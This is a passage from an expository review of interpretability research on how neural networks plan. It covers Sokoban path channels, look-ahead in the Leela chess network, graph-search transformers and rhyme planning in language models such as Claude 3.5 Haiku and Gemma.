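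The network turns this plan into moves by copying each box movement into the player's channels, shifted to the square where the player has to stand. To push a box down, for example, the player has to be one square above it. The player's channels also extend their own paths to the boxes. The next-move channels then pick out the instruction at the player's current square, and a small output network uses those channels to choose the action. As the player and boxes move, signals from the encoder erase the completed steps from the plan.

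### Following one plan by hand

The network represents its plan in the path channels and builds it using the kernels that connect them. If the "right" channel is active on B2, a box pushed from there will arrive at B3, so forward path extension activates "right" on B3. Backward path extension adds earlier moves. If "down" is active on C5, the box first has to reach C5, so the network activates "down" on B5. Other kernels add turns. A box that goes down from B5 may have arrived from the left, so "down" on B5 also activates "right" on B4. The kernels for turns are weaker than those for straight lines, so the network tends to extend a path straight until something blocks the path.

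Leaving out the gates and two of the four directions, we can sketch the update for the "right" channel as

$$\begin{aligned}R'(r,c) = {}& R(r,c) + a\,[R(r,c-1) + R(r,c+1)] \\ &+ b\,[D(r-1,c) + D(r,c+1)] - w\,D(r,c) + s(r,c).\end{aligned}$$

Here $R$ and $D$ are the values of the "right" and "down" channels at row $r$ (counting downwards) and column $c$. The terms with $a$ extend straight lines forwards and backwards, and the terms with $b$ add turns, where $a > b$. The term with $w$ makes the two directions compete for the same square. The last term, $s$, is the signal from the board. It is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

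In the example level, the network would start with "right" and "down" on the box's square, B2, and "down" on C5, just above the target. If we assume every path grows by one square per round, the two possible routes would then develop as follows.

| Round | Going right first | Going down first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Right" on B2, "down" on C5 | "Down" on B2 |
| 1 | "Right" on B3, "down" on B5 | "Down" on C2 |
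| 2 | "Right" on B4, from both ends | "Right" on D2 |
| 3 | Extra support reaches B3 | "Right" on D3 |
| 4 | Extra support reaches B2 | Negative value from the wall at D4 reaches D3 |

By round 2, the path from the box has met the path from the target. Each end now reinforces the other, so by round 4 "right" on B2 is stronger than "down" and suppresses it. Meanwhile, the route that starts by going down runs into the wall at D4, where the "right" channel is negative. The backward kernels pass this negative value along the route from D3 to D2, then C2, then B2, just as they would a positive one. This prunes the blocked route and leaves the following plan, with the first arrow on the box's own square.

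```
      1   2   3   4   5
 A    .   .   .   .   .
 B    P   →   →   →   ↓
 C    .   .   .   #   ↓
 D    .   .   .   #   T
```

The real network is more complicated. It can extend a path through several layers within one tick, has many channels per direction, and applies the gates at every stage. But it uses the same operations, and none of them requires processing a whole route at once.

### How well does the evidence support this account?

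Taufeeque and colleagues first checked that path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. They set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed the channel from the latest observation, which erased its memory but let it keep responding to the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as the non-path channels did.

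They then edited channels in 10,000 Boxoban situations to change the action the network was about to take. The scores are best-case, like those from the 2024 study, whose probes appear in the last two rows.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player channels together | 88.1% |
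| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Player probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action. Those channels are also among the 37 whose memory made little difference in the ablation, which makes sense if the network recomputes them for each move. The score for box channels is more informative about the plan, and is slightly better than the probe's. Player channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the cases where it is.

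These edits test only the next action, while Bush and colleagues' levels tested whether a network would follow a different route to the end. The tests complement each other, but each team ran only its own kind, on its own network.

To test competition between paths, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When they removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

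The researchers tested pruning by making the negative values near a wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, they looked for moments when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as competition between directions.

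A final test used the account to fix a weakness. The network had been trained on small boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. If path extension was responsible, strengthening its kernels should help. According to the paper's main text, multiplying these kernels by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level. But the appendix gives the successful factor as 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4, so the figure in the main text may be a mistake.

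According to the appendix, the researchers scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. The result therefore supports the general idea that paths fade because the recurrent connections are too weak for large boards, but it is weaker evidence that only the identified kernels matter.

### Does the network search?

The two studies of this network seem to disagree about whether it searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not search in the sense of generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and had no evidence that the network held several plans at once. Extra thinking time also didn't help more on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. The 2025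 paper, however, shows two complete routes active at the same time and describes the process as bidirectional search.

The later evidence settles the point about competing plans, but the network still doesn't appear to calculate a separate value for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the strength of a path channel plays a similar role, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. They tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

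The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. It doesn't compare route lengths, so it resembles the racer in the earlier path-finding example more than the measurer.

Whether this counts as evaluation depends on how strictly we read Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. The network uses something like the rules of movement to discard routes that would run into a wall, but it does so through local interactions between neighbouring squares, without giving any route an explicit score. If evaluation requires a plan's predicted outcome to determine the choice, discarding blocked routes could count, but the case is weaker for choosing between two routes that both work.

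The account also leaves some behaviour unexplained. The network sometimes pushes one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first, apparently to save steps, but the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square can also change which route the network chooses, for no obvious reason.

### Four retrained copies

Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels of the four retrained networks automatically by measuring how well each channel's activation distinguished squares where a given movement would happen from squares where it would not. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen square of the first kind has a higher activation than a randomly chosen square of the second. A channel received a label if its AUC was above 0.95. It counted as long-term if it predicted movements 50 steps ahead better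 than the next movement, and as short-term if it predicted the next movement better.

On the original network, this method found all four of the hand-labelled next-move channels that spread across the board and three of the four at the player's square. Its F1 score against the hand labels was 73.7% for box and player channels, so it made a fair number of mistakes. The channel counts depend heavily on the method. The replication table lists 31 box channels and 7 player channels for the original network, whereas hand labelling gave 20 and 10.

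All four copies had short-term and long-term channels, with 21 to 28 channels for boxes and 6 to 8 for the player. One copy had only two long-term channels, while the others had five each. The researchers averaged the kernels between the labelled channels and found that every copy extended paths forward and backward. They say in one place that all the networks also had competition between directions, and in another that most did.

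| Claim | Original network | Four retrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Channels predict future movements | Hand labels and AUC | Automatic labels |
| Kernels extend paths in both directions | Averaged weights | Averaged weights |
| Directions compete for a square | Averaged weights, removing kernels | Averaged weights |
| Path channels carry the plan between moves | Ablation | Not reported |
| Editing path channels changes the next move | Intervention on 10,000 situations | Not reported |
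| Negative values prune blocked paths | Intervention on 512 levels | Not reported |
| Stronger kernels help on larger boards | Weight scaling | Not reported |

The replication is better evidence than successful probes alone because it also covers the weights connecting the channels, as Olah and colleagues recommended. In a convolutional network, a kernel that copies "right" from each square to the next is fairly direct evidence of what the network does with that channel.

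But all the causal tests in the paper come from one network. We can reasonably expect the copies to prune blocked paths, because they have the kernels that would do it, but the study doesn't show that they rely on those kernels in the same way. An average can also hide variation, and in the original network most individual kernels deviate from the ideal pattern by a shift or an extra square or two.

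The automatic method also searched only for the kinds of channel already found in the first network, so it could confirm that a copy had them but would miss any mechanism that the first network lacked. A fairer test would be to have someone analyse one of the copies by hand without knowing the original result. Repeating the ablation on each copy would also help, and should be easy now that the automatic labels exist.

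### Two agents from two teams

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied provides another comparison. It was also a DRC(3,3) with 32 channels per layer, trained on the same 900,000 Boxoban levels with a similar reinforcement learning method. But the two teams trained their agents separately and made several different choices.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid of symbols for seven kinds of square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
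| Outer wall | Left out | Included |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Penalty per move | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Linear probes could read box directions square by square in both agents, and editing these directions changed where the boxes went. Both agents also solved more levels when given extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saw paths growing from boxes and targets in their agent, and the 2025 analysis found kernels that would produce this pattern in the other agent. So the basic representation and the algorithm's outline do not seem to depend on whether the network receives symbols or colours, or on the exact penalty for moving.

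The results conflict most obviously on the player's movements. Bush and colleagues redirected the player in at least 90% of their levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 probes succeeded in only 20.7% of cases, even by the best-case score. Differences between the tests probably explain this gap more than differences between the agents. Bush and colleagues used simple levels in which the player had a choice of two paths, and they discouraged the network from using every square of the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares in hard levels, often when the player was about to push a box. The teams also defined the player's direction differently, one by how the player enters a square and the other by how it leaves. Running both tests on both agents would show whether the agents themselves differ.

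We also don't know whether Bush and colleagues' agent has path channels. Their probe, which reads one square, worked well, but it should work equally well whether each channel represents a direction or the agent spreads each direction across all 32 channels. The four copies in the replication came from the other team's training setup, so they don't help with this question. The two agents appear to represent some of the same information and use the same algorithm in outline, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that they implement it the same way.

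The studies also aren't entirely independent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, and the 2024 team adapted parts of its probe design from Bush and colleagues. Both teams therefore looked for the same kind of plan, and could have missed any other kind of representation the agents also used. The overlap doesn't make the individual results less reliable.

### One architecture confirming itself

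The DRC architecture makes the similarity between these networks less surprising. Its activations form grids that match the board, so the network can store an instruction for each square at the matching position. Its kernels move information one square at a time and apply the same rule everywhere, which is almost exactly what path extension needs, and its recurrent connections let it apply that rule repeatedly. The architecture therefore supplied much of the structure, though training still had to find the right weights.

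The four copies therefore show that this combination of architecture, task and training method produces path channels fairly reliably, and that the random seed mainly affects their number and location. A network with a different structure might plan differently. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, but it is convolutional too and has the same grid-shaped activations.

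Sokoban itself may also favour the method. Bush and colleagues point out that the game is unusually well suited to working from both ends, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start and finish. In chess, there is no single final position to work back from, and the opponent can block the route at every other move.

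## What planning mechanisms have been found in chess, maze and graph networks?

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. The search plays out possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the network also looks ahead on its own. It studied the policy network without the search. This network takes a single position and gives every legal move a probability.

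### A network that learned from search

The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so each square has its own activations in every layer, and attention can move information between any two squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The input also encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. As with the Sokoban network, the designers built in part of the structure needed for look-ahead.

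The network learned to predict how an earlier version of Leela had divided its search among the possible moves in many positions. Training therefore rewarded it for identifying in a single pass the moves that the search had favored after examining many continuations. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is far stronger than most amateurs but weaker than the best human players.

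### Finding positions that call for look-ahead

A network could play many positions well by rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where such rules probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line of play. They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network gave more than a 10% chance to any of the player's moves in that line. From the rest, they kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

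In one chess position, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as a move. If the network plans this line, its activations at h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred small changes to the board, such as an extra pawn, and picked one that ruined Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then patched in activations from the changed position, one square and one layer at a time. Because the weaker network hardly responds to the change, any effect should mostly come from something more sophisticated than simple pattern recognition.

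They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, patching the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, the largest effect shifted to the first move's target square, which feeds directly into the output.

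### From the third move back to the first

One attention head explains part of this shift. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, which set how strongly each of the 64 squares reads from each square. In head L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), the first move's target square often reads strongly from the third move's target square. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

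Other heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows how a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, they blocked information from leaving its target square through the rook heads, but still let the network represent the move itself. In puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, this kind of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

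Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target square, $t_3$, given the first move's, $t_1$. It scores each square $y$ in the same way that an attention head would:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_y$ holds the activations at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe alone cannot account for the 92%.

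Together, these results are good evidence for a plan representation, but they come from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. This happens in only 47% of the original puzzles. Where the two squares differed, most of the effects were weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 weights combined.

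### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the same network on lines of up to seven moves and sorts the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, for example, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, while no single head had a strong effect in 122 and 123 puzzles. The same pattern could also matter later in a line. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the third and fourth moves land on one square and the fifth on another, but almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the fourth and fifth moves share a square. Cruz suggests that the network applies one mechanism at several points in a line, though a few groups of puzzles did not fit his account.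 By the seventh move, patching had only a small effect and the probe did little better than on a random network.

The head that carries the information also depends on the puzzle. L12H12 was more important when the line soon led to checkmate, and L12H17, in the same layer, was more important when it didn't. Two chess networks could therefore appear to use different mechanisms simply because researchers tested them on different kinds of puzzle.

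Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. From about four million puzzles, he selected some 600 in which the network gave each of two first moves at least a 30% chance and strongly predicted how each line would continue. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. L12H12 also seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

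This suggests that the network represents two lines at once, but doesn't show that it compares them. The two first moves share most of the probability, so anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group he plotted. Cruz says his evidence cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

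### Looking ahead and still playing the wrong move

Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so their results don't show whether it also looks ahead when it fails. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from each layer by passing its activations to the output stage as if the later layers contributed nothing. They found many "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the network finally chooses another. Using filters otherwise like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

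The forgotten puzzles showed the same kinds of evidence for look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's target square still affected the network's output, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate puzzle, zeroing the special weight in L12H12 reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network evidently used the future move, but not enough to choose the right first move.

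Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think that its late layers have learned a preference for safety, which is sensible in ordinary games but wrong in these positions. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but with the same steering the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general test set that no layer had solved before. The steering may help partly by making the network more likely to sacrifice, whether or not it had already found the solution.

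The training objective doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. When the researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the network would have been penalised for its answers if these positions had come up in training.

A survey that tested for look-ahead only in networks that play well could miss some that have the mechanism but often override it. Such a survey has barely begun for chess, because all three studies analysed the same network. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, but ran causal tests on only one network.

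### Climbing a tree from the goal

Nobody has written out the whole algorithm that Leela uses. Researchers have come closer to a full description with small transformers that find paths through graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges). *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer trained on 16-node trees, which are graphs where every node except the root has exactly one parent. The network's input was a list of edges, followed by a goal and the root, and it learned to predict the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It had six layers with one attention head each, and tokens could attend only to earlier tokens. It found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

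The researchers call its main method backward chaining:

1. The first layer copies each parent to its child's position, so that one position holds both ends of the edge. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction.
2. The second layer finds the edge that leads to the goal and copies the parent to the final position.
3. Each later layer repeats this with the node that the previous layer found, climbing one level at a time.

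Starting from the goal rather than the root avoids having to guess which branch to take, because each node can have several children but only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about a transformer that writes out its steps, which has to find the path from goal to root before reversing it.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their account with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the account is right. If the head in layer 4 writes only the node three steps above the goal, its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node there. On paths of up to five edges, these swaps preserved almost all of the network's performance.

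This method can follow paths of at most five edges, because the first of the six layers only reads the edges. For longer paths, the network also uses the positions of tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as commas. At some of these positions, it climbs from other nodes in parallel, before it has read the goal. The final position then joins the pieces that overlap. Patching the spare positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. If the network still can't find the path, it uses a rule of thumb and favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

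### Growing a set at every node

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses a similar task but reports a different algorithm. The graphs had no loops, but a node could have several parents. The network received the edges, a start and a goal, and learned to output only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The main version also had six layers with one attention head each, but every token could read from every other.

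In their account, the network searches from all nodes at once. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it within a few steps. In each layer, the network takes the set stored at one of those reachable nodes and adds it to the node's own set, so the sets can double their reach with every layer. The network could equally well work in reverse, storing the nodes from which each node can be reached.

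To test this, the researchers changed individual attention weights on 2,000 inputs to see which ones mattered, then traced the information that each of these depended on. An input supported the account if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the output. Almost all inputs passed this test in the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights.

### One graph, two algorithms

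The tree below has two branches. The network starts at A and has to choose between B and F to reach the goal, E.

```
A → B → C → D → E
A → F → G → H
```

If both algorithms work as described and path merging always joins the largest sets available, they proceed as follows.

| After layer | Backward chaining: nodes at the final position | Path merging: set at B | Path merging: set at F |
|---|---|---|---|
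| 1 | E | B, C | F, G |
| 2 | D, E | B, C, D | F, G, H |
| 3 | C, D, E | B, C, D, E | F, G, H |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E | F, G, H |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E | F, G, H |

Backward chaining reaches A in layer 5, directly after B, so B is the next step. It never visits F. Path merging finds the answer by layer 3, when E is in B's set but not in F's. It also computes where F leads, which doesn't help here but would if the goal were H.

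Some matrix algebra makes the difference clearer. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if an edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $M = I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Entry $(i,j)$ of $M^n$ is positive exactly when $j$ is reachable from $i$ in at most $n$ steps. If $\mathbf{g}$ is a vector with a 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, the two algorithms compute

$$\mathbf{g},\ M\mathbf{g},\ M^2\mathbf{g},\ M^3\mathbf{g},\ \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad M,\ M^2,\ M^4,\ M^8,\ \dots$$

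Backward chaining tracks one goal and gains one step per layer, while path merging tracks every pair of nodes and doubles its reach with each layer. With six layers, backward chaining can cover 5 steps and path merging can, in theory, cover 32.

### How different are the two algorithms?

The two networks had the same number of layers and heads and did almost the same task, so transformers seem able to plan in different ways. Several differences between the studies might explain this. Climbing from the goal never requires a choice in a tree, but it can in a graph whose nodes have several parents. Saparov and colleagues also trained their most successful networks on graphs that often needed a search of many steps, up to 20, so one step per layer would not have been enough. Since their networks could read the input in both directions, a node's position could also collect information from edges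 that came later in the list.

Backward chaining and path merging also overlap. The tree network uses its spare tokens to build paths from several nodes in parallel, then joins them, which is a limited form of path merging. Saparov and colleagues found that many merges did not use the largest sets available. The smallest possible merge adds a single edge to a path, as does a step of backward chaining, so their test would probably count at least some backward chaining as path merging.

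The methods of analysis differ too. Causal scrubbing tests whether each head writes one particular node. The reconstruction method looks for merges and discards attention operations that don't fit its categories, and it could miss a second algorithm running alongside the first. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. Applying both methods to both networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the networks rather than the methods. On current evidence, both networks build chains of edges and join them where they overlap, but they seem to do this in a different order and in different locations.

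Neither study compares algorithms across seeds. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks from different seeds at each graph size, but used them to measure how often training succeeded.

Theory suggests that a transformer's architecture doesn't determine which algorithm it learns, even for simple graph tasks. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to $3^L$ steps across. Its method is equivalent to taking powers of the adjacency matrix $A$, which records which nodes are directly linked. Whether it learns this method or a cruder one depends on the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that two layers are enough for efficient depth-first search, which follows one path and backs up at dead ends.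 Each further layer doubles how far ahead the transformer can check before every move.

### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

A maze is also a graph, with squares as nodes and openings between them as edges. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes and found that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the activations at a single token. They also identified "adjacency heads", which help the network find a valid next square.

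In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies and colleagues (2024) traced how two such transformers assemble the map. In both, attention heads in the first layer gather information about each connection at the semicolons in the maze's description. One network used three of its eight first-layer heads for this, and the other used all four. Each of the three heads in the first network showed a clear spatial pattern, but the division of labour in the second was much less clear.

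The tree network's first layer does something very similar when it puts both ends of an edge in one position. This is the clearest case of a shared operation in these graph and maze networks. It may just be what any transformer has to do when its input lists connections as separate tokens, since it can't follow an edge until it has linked the two ends.

However, a network could represent every opening in a maze without planning a route, choosing each step by a rule of thumb such as heading towards the exit. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises the work of Spies and colleagues as showing that the maze representations are causal, and that the transformers can still reason with them when more connection features are active than in training. This is evidence that the networks use these maze representations, but not that they represent a plan for the route they choose.

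### Comparing the networks

| | Leela | Tree transformer | Graph transformer | Maze transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 15 layers, attention in both directions | 6 layers, attention to earlier tokens only | 6 layers, attention in both directions | Small transformers that predict one token at a time |
| Training signal | Results of an earlier network's searches | Correct path from root to goal | Next node on a correct path | Solutions to mazes |
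| What it represents | Future moves, on the squares where pieces land | Part of the path, mostly at the final position | Reachable nodes, at each node's position | The maze's connections, including all of them at one token |
| Direction of computation | Information passes from the third move to the first, and onwards from the third | From goal to root | Forward or backward | Connections first, then valid next squares |
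| Evidence on alternatives | Two lines active at once, with no demonstrated comparison | A rule of thumb for choosing between children | Sets for rejected branches as well as the correct one | The map includes corridors off the route |

Planning "backwards" can mean different things when applied to the networks in the table. The tree transformer starts from a known goal and finds earlier nodes in reverse order, and the Sokoban network also grows paths back from its targets. In Leela, L12H12 carries information from a later move to an earlier one, which doesn't show that the network found the later move first. It may have evaluated the knight sacrifice first, computed that the rook could then give checkmate, and sent that result back to the knight's square. Whichever direction the search ran in, look-ahead can affect the present move only if information about later moves is sent back.

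## Do language models share a mechanism for planning ahead?

Networks that play Sokoban or find paths receive their goal as part of the input. Language models usually have to form their own, because most texts could continue in many ways. In a rhyming couplet, the first line partly sets the goal. It fixes the sound that should end the second line but leaves the word open, so researchers know roughly what a plan would contain and when the model would carry it out. Much of the causal evidence about planning in language models comes from couplets, and the main studies disagree about how many models plan them.

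### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in a summary that the second line had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot.

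The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the output of every later MLP instead of just one. At the line break, before Haiku had started the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, with a phrase that suits a habit replacing a comparison that leads naturally to an animal. When the researchers injected a feature for "green", Haiku produced that word even though it didn't fit the context.

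Haiku therefore seems to plan both forwards and backwards in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, at least in these examples. According to Jacopin's summary in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), the injected word appeared in the new line 70% of the time across 25 poems, and Lindsey and colleagues noticed features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Haiku's weights are private. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations at the last word of the first line, which turned out to be important in open models. The circuit diagrams also don't explain attention patterns, so they don't show how the plan gets from the line break to the words that depend on it.

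### Where open models store the rhyme

Maar and colleagues looked for similar plans in 23 open models using a simpler method. They collected first lines ending in ten different sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and averaged a model's activations over the lines for each sound. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{1}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{2}$ are the averages for two sounds at the same layer and position, the steering vector from the first sound to the second is

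$$\mathbf{s}_{1\to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{2} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{1}).$$

They added this vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. Gemma-2-9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

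Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, and only the models that were worst at rhyming produced it much less often. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Ma and Rui asked the same question about position using activation patching. They ran a model on pairs of similar first lines, such as "The children laughed in bliss" and "The children laughed in joy", and copied activations from one run into the other. They call a token position and layer a causally active planning site if copying the activations there redirects the rhyme. They tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

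In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but much less well after about layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same point. Its effect peaked in layer 33, where 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this shift from the last word to the line break a handoff. In the other 13 models, patching the line break had little or no effect in any layer. The largest Qwen and Llama models instead relied on the last word throughout.

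The peak figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui sampled 20 completions for each pair, but completions of one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts, and the rates ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Their interval accounts for this, but five pairs are too few to show how the result varies across rhyme sounds or styles of verse.

The finding about position has broader support. Ma and Rui used steering vectors to repeat the test on the largest model in each family, with ten rhyme sounds and 1,000 training prompts. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break, between layers 30 and 40, produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering at the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues also found the effect in Gemma-3-27B. The only other model in which they found it, Gemma-2-9B, was not among those Ma and Rui tested, so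 the two studies do not contradict each other about where models store the rhyme.

Differences in how the models split text into tokens don't seem to be enough to explain this. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate, and patching the line break had no effect in those with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

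### How the rhyme reaches the end of the second line

Gemma-3-27B has to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break before using it there. To find the attention heads that do this, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly the line break attends to the last word, then patched the highest-ranked heads together. Patching three or fewer heads had almost no effect, but patching five redirected the rhyme in 46% of completions.

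In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the activations at the last word, recorded each head's resulting output at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. When they patched the same five heads, 57% of completions used the new rhyme, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. Patching more than five heads didn't raise the rate, and with fifteen it fell to 32%. These figures also come from the five prompt pairs, so the exact set of heads may not generalise.

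Maar and colleagues studied a later step in a different model, Gemma-2-9B. They looked for attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second, and found two with a large effect. Both heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they strongly affect word choice only at certain positions, usually near the end of the line. MLPs in later layers then turn the rhyme information into particular words.

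To measure the two heads' contribution, the researchers compared the scores the model gave to the first tokens of two continuations. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years, enduring", the model normally prefers "every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it prefers "sun and rain". The difference in scores, counted in favour of the second continuation, was $-2.6$ without steering and $5.48$ with it. Copying only the two heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run gave $4.61$, so they accounted for

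$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

of the change.

| First line ends in | Normal continuation | Steered continuation | Change due to the two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | 89% |
| "pain" | "in vain" | "quite sick" | 59% |
| "wing" | "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | 93% |
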